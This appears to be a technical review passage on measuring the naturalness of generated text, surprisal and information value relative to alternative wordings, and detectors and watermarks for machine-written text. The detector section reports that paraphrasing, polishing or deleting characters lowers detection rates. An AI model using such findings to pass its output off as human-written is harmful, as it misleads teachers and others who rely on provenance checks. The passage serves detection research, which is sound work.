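Franca and Tong recommend comparing whole collections of generated and human texts with several measures. Besides MAUVE, these include the gradient moment, which compares how the two collections would change GPT-2's parameters in training, and energy distance, which compares features such as the entities that texts mention. They also propose their own measure, the Jeffreys coding divergence. They fit one compression program to human text and another to generated text, then compress new texts from each source with both. The score is the average number of extra bits per byte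 when a text is compressed with the program fitted to the other source. If human text compresses poorly with the program fitted to generated text, this indicates that the generator misses things people write, and the reverse indicates that it writes things people don't.

No single measure is enough to judge how natural text looks. Mirror's coding divergence of 0.479 is only slightly worse than CoBit-M's 0.456, and Mirror scored better than two of the trained models on a measure based on short character sequences. Franca and Tong therefore also recommend having a strong language model compare pairs of texts. One such judge had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the judgments of nine people who compared 35-word excerpts. These people rated excerpts from two diffusion models above real web text, but that ranking is uncertain because there were only a few dozen comparisons per source.

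Neither people nor models can detect a loss of variety by judging texts one at a time. A generator that always produced the same excellent paragraph would get the highest possible average rating. Franca and Tong suggest measuring the entropy of the tokens at each position across samples as well, which is zero for Periodic. Mirror still passes that check because it copies within each text.

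## Judging an output against its low-perplexity alternatives

Whether a wording looks chosen or ordinary depends on how many other wordings of the same content were about as likely. Suppose a model can express an answer in four ways. If each has probability 0.25, the lexicographic entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 nats and no wording stands out. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.17 nats. Each of the rare wordings has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, so a reader who sees one has some reason to ask why the model used it.

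A surprisal of 4.6 nats isn't remarkable in itself. If there were 100 equally likely wordings, every one of them would have it.

| Available wordings | Wording used | Surprisal | Lexicographic entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.25 | Any | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| One at 0.97, three at 0.01 | The common one | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| One at 0.97, three at 0.01 | A rare one | 4.61 | 0.17 | 4.44 |
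| A hundred at 0.01 | Any | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |

The last column applies the expected information hypothesis to different wordings of the same meaning. The difference in probability between a common wording and a rare one is hard to see in their perplexities. If the four wordings have 20 tokens each and the common one has a perplexity of 2, a rare one has a perplexity of about 2.5, which is also low.

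A rare wording is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, since the model uses one of the three in 3% of its answers. The strength of the evidence depends on who else might have written the text. A writer who uses all four wordings equally often is 25 times as likely as the model to use a particular rare one. If the model also uses all four equally often, the wording is no evidence of which of them wrote the text. A preference among equally likely wordings can be detected only over repeated answers. Without a preference, the chance that five independent answers all use the same wording is 1 in 256.

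### Odd content in fluent sentences

The same comparison works for meanings. Because the surprisals of meaning and wording add up, a strange claim in predictable words can have a lower perplexity than a normal claim in unusual words. Here are two answers of 20 tokens:

| Answer | Probability of the meaning | Probability of the wording, given the meaning | Total surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
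| Odd claim, usual wording | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Usual claim, one of 1,000 equally likely wordings | 0.97 | 0.001 | 6.94 | 1.41 |

Comparing the odd claim with the other claims the model could have made shows that 99% of the model's answers mean something else. Judged by perplexity alone, the odd claim would seem slightly more natural.

This comparison works only if the model gives odd content a low probability, which models often fail to do. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One sentence describes an unlikely event, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the other describes an impossible one, such as a brake giving the ticket. "Brake" fits the topic better than "explorer", and on English pairs of this kind every model preferred the impossible sentence at least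 half of the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones. The test is deliberately hard, and the models did much better when the possible event was also typical. But the results show that a model's probabilities partly reflect which words go together, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

High surprisal also doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) tests whether surprisal is a sign of bad grammar by comparing 50 ordinary sentences with sets of rarer, ungrammatical, pragmatically odd and semantically odd ones. It concludes that surprisal is not a reliable sign.

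### Alternatives with the same goal

Before comparing an utterance with its alternatives, one has to decide which alternatives count. Someone who begins "My boss confirmed" might continue "that we were absolutely crazy". "That we were completely irrational" makes the same point in different words. "That the meeting has been rescheduled" is an equally normal continuation but makes a different point. Comparing the remark only with alternatives that make the same point tests its wording, while comparing it with all plausible alternatives tests wording and content together.

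In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) compared 309 remarks from recorded telephone conversations with two kinds of alternatives. They cut each remark after its main verb and had GPT-4o write both paraphrases of the original ending and free continuations. They then used GPT-2 to calculate the surprisal of every version.

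| Alternatives | Human ending has the lowest surprisal | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | 53.4% | 16.5% |
| Any plausible continuation | 15.2% | 7.2% |

People thus tended to use the most predictable wording, although their meaning was much less predictable. When a second analysis compared endings two at a time, lower surprisal predicted the human choice about seven times as strongly among alternatives with the same goal. Part of the effect may come from the paraphrases, some of which may have been awkward because GPT-4o had to produce at least ten different ones for each remark.

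### Information value

Surprisal treats every string as unrelated to every other. If a reply differs from the expected one by a single synonym, its surprisal can be high even though nobody would find it strange. Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, therefore measure how far an utterance is from the things a speaker might plausibly have said:

information value of y in context x = d(y, A)

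Here A is a set of alternatives sampled from a language model given x. The distance d is either one of the word and part-of-speech distances described earlier, computed over runs of one to three words or tags, or an embedding distance that compares meaning. The result is either the average distance to the alternatives or the distance to the nearest one.

Suppose the alternatives are "Fares rose quickly" and "Prices climbed rapidly", and the speaker says "Fares fell quickly". The single-word distances are 0.33 and 1, so the average is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.33. Both tag distances are zero. The utterance therefore counts as ordinary in structure and fairly ordinary in vocabulary, although it contradicts both alternatives.

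Giulianelli and colleagues sampled up to 100 alternatives per context from small models such as GPT-2 and compared the results with five sets of human data. Two sets contain ratings of how plausible a turn is as the next one in a conversation. A third contains ratings of Wikipedia sentences that were machine-translated into another language and back. The other two contain sentence reading times. The table gives the rank correlation for the best version of each measure. Correlations with ratings should be negative, because unexpected utterances should seem less acceptable.

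| Human data | Information value | Type of distance | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, spoken dialogue | −0.70 | Meaning | −0.51 |
| Ratings, written dialogue | −0.58 | Meaning | −0.46 |
| Ratings, translated sentences | −0.23 | Structure | −0.56 |
| Reading times, eye tracking | 0.42 | Structure | 0.50 |
| Reading times, word by word | 0.22 | Words | 0.22 |

Information value did better on dialogue, and surprisal did much better on the translated sentences. The dialogue test suits a measure of meaning because nine of the ten turns people rated for each conversation were picked at random from elsewhere in the collection, and most were probably off topic. Choosing the best version of each measure on the same data used to evaluate it also raises the scores in both columns, probably more for information value, which had more settings to choose from.

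In both dialogue sets, the distance in meaning between a reply and its nearest alternative predicted the ratings best. A reply apparently needs to resemble only one of the things a listener might expect. For written dialogue, the measure had about 20 times more explanatory power with the real conversation as context than with no context. For eye-tracked reading, surprisal was a better predictor than information value, but adding information value improved the fit by 58%, so the two measures capture partly different things.

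Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, show how the two are related. They define a surprisal that gives a word credit for the probability of similar words:

h_z(w) = − ln Σ_v z(w, v) × p(v)

where z is a similarity from 0 to 1. If only identical words count as similar, this is ordinary surprisal. If z is one minus a distance, the sum is one minus the average distance, so

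h_z = − ln(1 − information value)

and the two measures always rank words in the same order. The formula also works for whole strings. For a rare wording in the four-wordings example, the value is 4.6 nats if only exact repeats count. If the other three wordings have a similarity of 0.8 to it, the value is 0.22 nats, and if all four count as equivalent, it is zero. With z equal to 1 inside each meaning class and 0 between classes, h_z is the surprisal of the meaning, and its average is the semantic entropy.

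The evidence that readers respond to this adjusted surprisal is mixed. With similarity based on embeddings, it improved predictions of reading times beyond ordinary surprisal on two collections of long texts, but not on two collections of shorter texts.

### Detectors that compare a text with its alternatives

Researchers have used the same reasoning to detect machine-written text. The simplest detector flags any passage with low perplexity, on the assumption that models write more predictably than people. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself instead. Their method masks two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are hidden, has another model fill the gaps, and repeats this about 100 times. The score is

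ln p(passage) − average of ln p(altered version)

DetectGPT is based on the hypothesis that small changes nearly always make a model's own text less probable under that model, but can make human text more or less probable. The altered versions roughly keep the meaning, so the method comes close to comparing a wording with similar wordings. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. On news articles generated by five models, the AUROC was 0.97 for DetectGPT and 0.83 for average log-probability.

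Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, made this about 340 times faster. Their method leaves the passage alone and considers, at each position, the other tokens that the model could have put there. With a single model, the score is

(sum of the token entropies − surprisal of the passage) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is that of the surprisal if each token were redrawn from the model's probabilities. Averaged over five models and three kinds of text, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.50, log-probability alone 0.87, and the standardised difference 0.99. A text's surprisal became far more informative once it was compared with the expected value at each point.

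Text sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities should score zero on average, because its average surprisal equals the entropy of those probabilities. The machine texts typically scored around 3 and the human ones around 0, so the generators' settings probably favoured likely tokens. A high score means the text is unusually predictable for its context, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, focused on the unknown prompt. Asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos". Given the request, this is predictable. Without it, the text has a higher perplexity than most human writing, and a simple detector would credit it to a person. Binoculars therefore divides by an expected value:

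score = average surprisal of the actual tokens / average surprisal expected for tokens drawn from a second, similar model

A low Binoculars score suggests that a text was machine-generated. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901. On three datasets, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human-written texts.

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it wrongly classified three as machine-written because models have memorised them. One was the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, both before and after someone corrected the grammar. Hans and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of similar essays.

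### Newer generators and false alarms

These detectors have not performed well on text from newer models. In November 2026, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues) tested them on three collections of human and machine text. HART includes text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DetectRL-X includes text from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GEN includes text from eight open models, among them Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

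| Detector | HART | DetectRL-X | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On GEN, the three older scores did slightly worse than chance because some of the models wrote text that was less predictable to the scoring model than human text. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.78 for the larger GPT-OSS model but 0.03 for the smaller one, where it nearly always ranked machine text as more human than human text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) report the usual pattern in *Detecting the Machine*, where answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B had systematically lower perplexity than human answers and gave an AUROC of about 0.91. Machine text is evidently more predictable than human text for only some generators. Baidya and colleagues also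 found no detector that worked reliably across models and subjects.

Context Perturbation Discrepancy is Tang and colleagues' own method. It scores each token twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the token just before it. The gain is the increase in the token's log-probability from seeing the rest of the text. The method then subtracts the gain that the scoring model expects on average at that position:

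deviation = ln( p(token | all the preceding text) / p(token | last token only) ) − expected gain

Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5 given the full text, but 0.1 and 0.9 given only the last token. Their gains are 1.61 and −0.59 nats. The expected gain is 0.51, so they deviate from it by 1.10 and −1.10. Fast-DetectGPT gives both tokens the same score, because each has a surprisal equal to the entropy. The new method counts the first as a sign of machine text and the second as a sign of human text.

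The expected gain does most of the work. Without it, the AUROCs fall to 0.66, 0.59 and 0.58.

The method found 80% of machine texts on average while flagging at most 5% of human texts. Suppose a model wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 essays. The method would flag 80 of those and up to 45 of the 900 human essays, so up to 36% of the accused students would have written their own essays.

The false-positive rate also varies across settings. Tang and colleagues set a threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on English text from GEN. The same threshold flagged 6.95% of human texts in the English part of DetectRL-X and 11.82% in the Spanish part. The rate was above 5% in seven of the eight languages. If the detector had the Spanish false-positive rate and still caught the same share of machine essays, 57% of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

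This comparison distinguishes human from machine text less well after either has been edited. When a model heavily edited human drafts, the AUROC for telling them from direct machine output fell from 0.94 to 0.78. Polishing machine drafts with a model lowered the share detected from 66% to 45%, and deleting some characters lowered it to 21%.

In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) use a shuffled version of the same text as the alternative. Their detector measures the change in perplexity after shuffling, which they find varies more for machine text than for human text. Across 18 languages and 11 kinds of attack, they report false-positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods.

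### The scoring model, the prompt and the missing alternatives

All of these comparisons depend on a model's estimates of what was likely, so changing the model can change the result. When Tang and colleagues replaced their scoring model, Falcon-7B, with its instruction-tuned version, the AUROC on GEN fell from 0.94 to 0.80. The average score barely changed for machine texts, from 4.57 to 4.62, but rose from 0.06 to 1.49 for human texts. A threshold set for the original model would therefore flag more human texts as machine-written if used with the instruction-tuned one. Using the generator's own probabilities would avoid a mismatch between the generator and the scoring model, but *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that these are often unavailable for proprietary models.

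An ordinary wording can look strange to someone who doesn't know the prompt. In the four-wordings example, suppose the user asked the model to avoid the usual phrase, and it now picks each of the other three a third of the time. Given that request, the surprisal and the entropy are both 1.10 nats. Someone who sees only the question would calculate a surprisal of 4.6 nats and an entropy of 0.17. Binoculars reduces this problem by using the text so far in place of the prompt, but this works least well at the start of a text, before the unusual subject has come up.

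A sample also leaves out most of the alternatives. A wording with probability 0.01 is missing from 90% of samples of ten answers and from 37% of samples of 100, so its absence is weak evidence that the model wouldn't use it. Long texts almost never recur word for word in a sample, so one has to compare their probabilities, as the detectors do, or their distances, as information value does. Asking a model for paraphrases finds more wordings of the same content, but doesn't show how often the model would use each one when not asked to paraphrase.

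### Why watermarks need entropy

A provenance watermark is a statistical trace that a developer builds into a model's output. Someone with a secret key can later check a text for the trace instead of guessing its origin from its style. Roughly, the key influences choices the model would otherwise make at random. In the strictest schemes, called undetectable, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish watermarked output from ordinary output, so the watermark must leave the probabilities of the possible answers effectively unchanged.

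A watermark can't usefully identify a model's output when the model has only one likely answer. If the model says "Paris" 97% of the time, the watermarked model must do so too, and a detector that accepted "Paris" as proof of origin would flag everyone who wrote it. With four equally likely answers, an unmarked answer would match the one the watermark key favours a quarter of the time. A false-positive rate of one in a million requires about a million equally likely texts, which is a string entropy of 13.8 nats.

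A watermark that has to survive editing needs more entropy. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, explain that earlier undetectable schemes of this kind generally required a fixed share of the tokens to have an entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is 16.6 bits, the entropy of a uniform choice among them. Real models rarely have that much entropy per token. An older scheme works with much less entropy, but only if long blocks of the text remain unedited.

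Mazor and colleagues prove that, whatever the size of the vocabulary, the watermark survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens if a fixed share of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch have at least one bit of entropy each. One bit is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. Proving that the watermark also survives random deletions requires further assumptions.

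One bit per token is realistic for tuned models. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 2.17 for stories, which corresponds to an average of 1.12 bits per token. Tuning can lower the branching factor to 1.2 at the start of an answer, or 0.26 bits per token, so short answers are the hardest to watermark. The entropy can come from wording as well as meaning. A long explanation of a settled fact may therefore have room for a watermark even if its semantic entropy is zero, while a one-word answer to the same question has almost no room.
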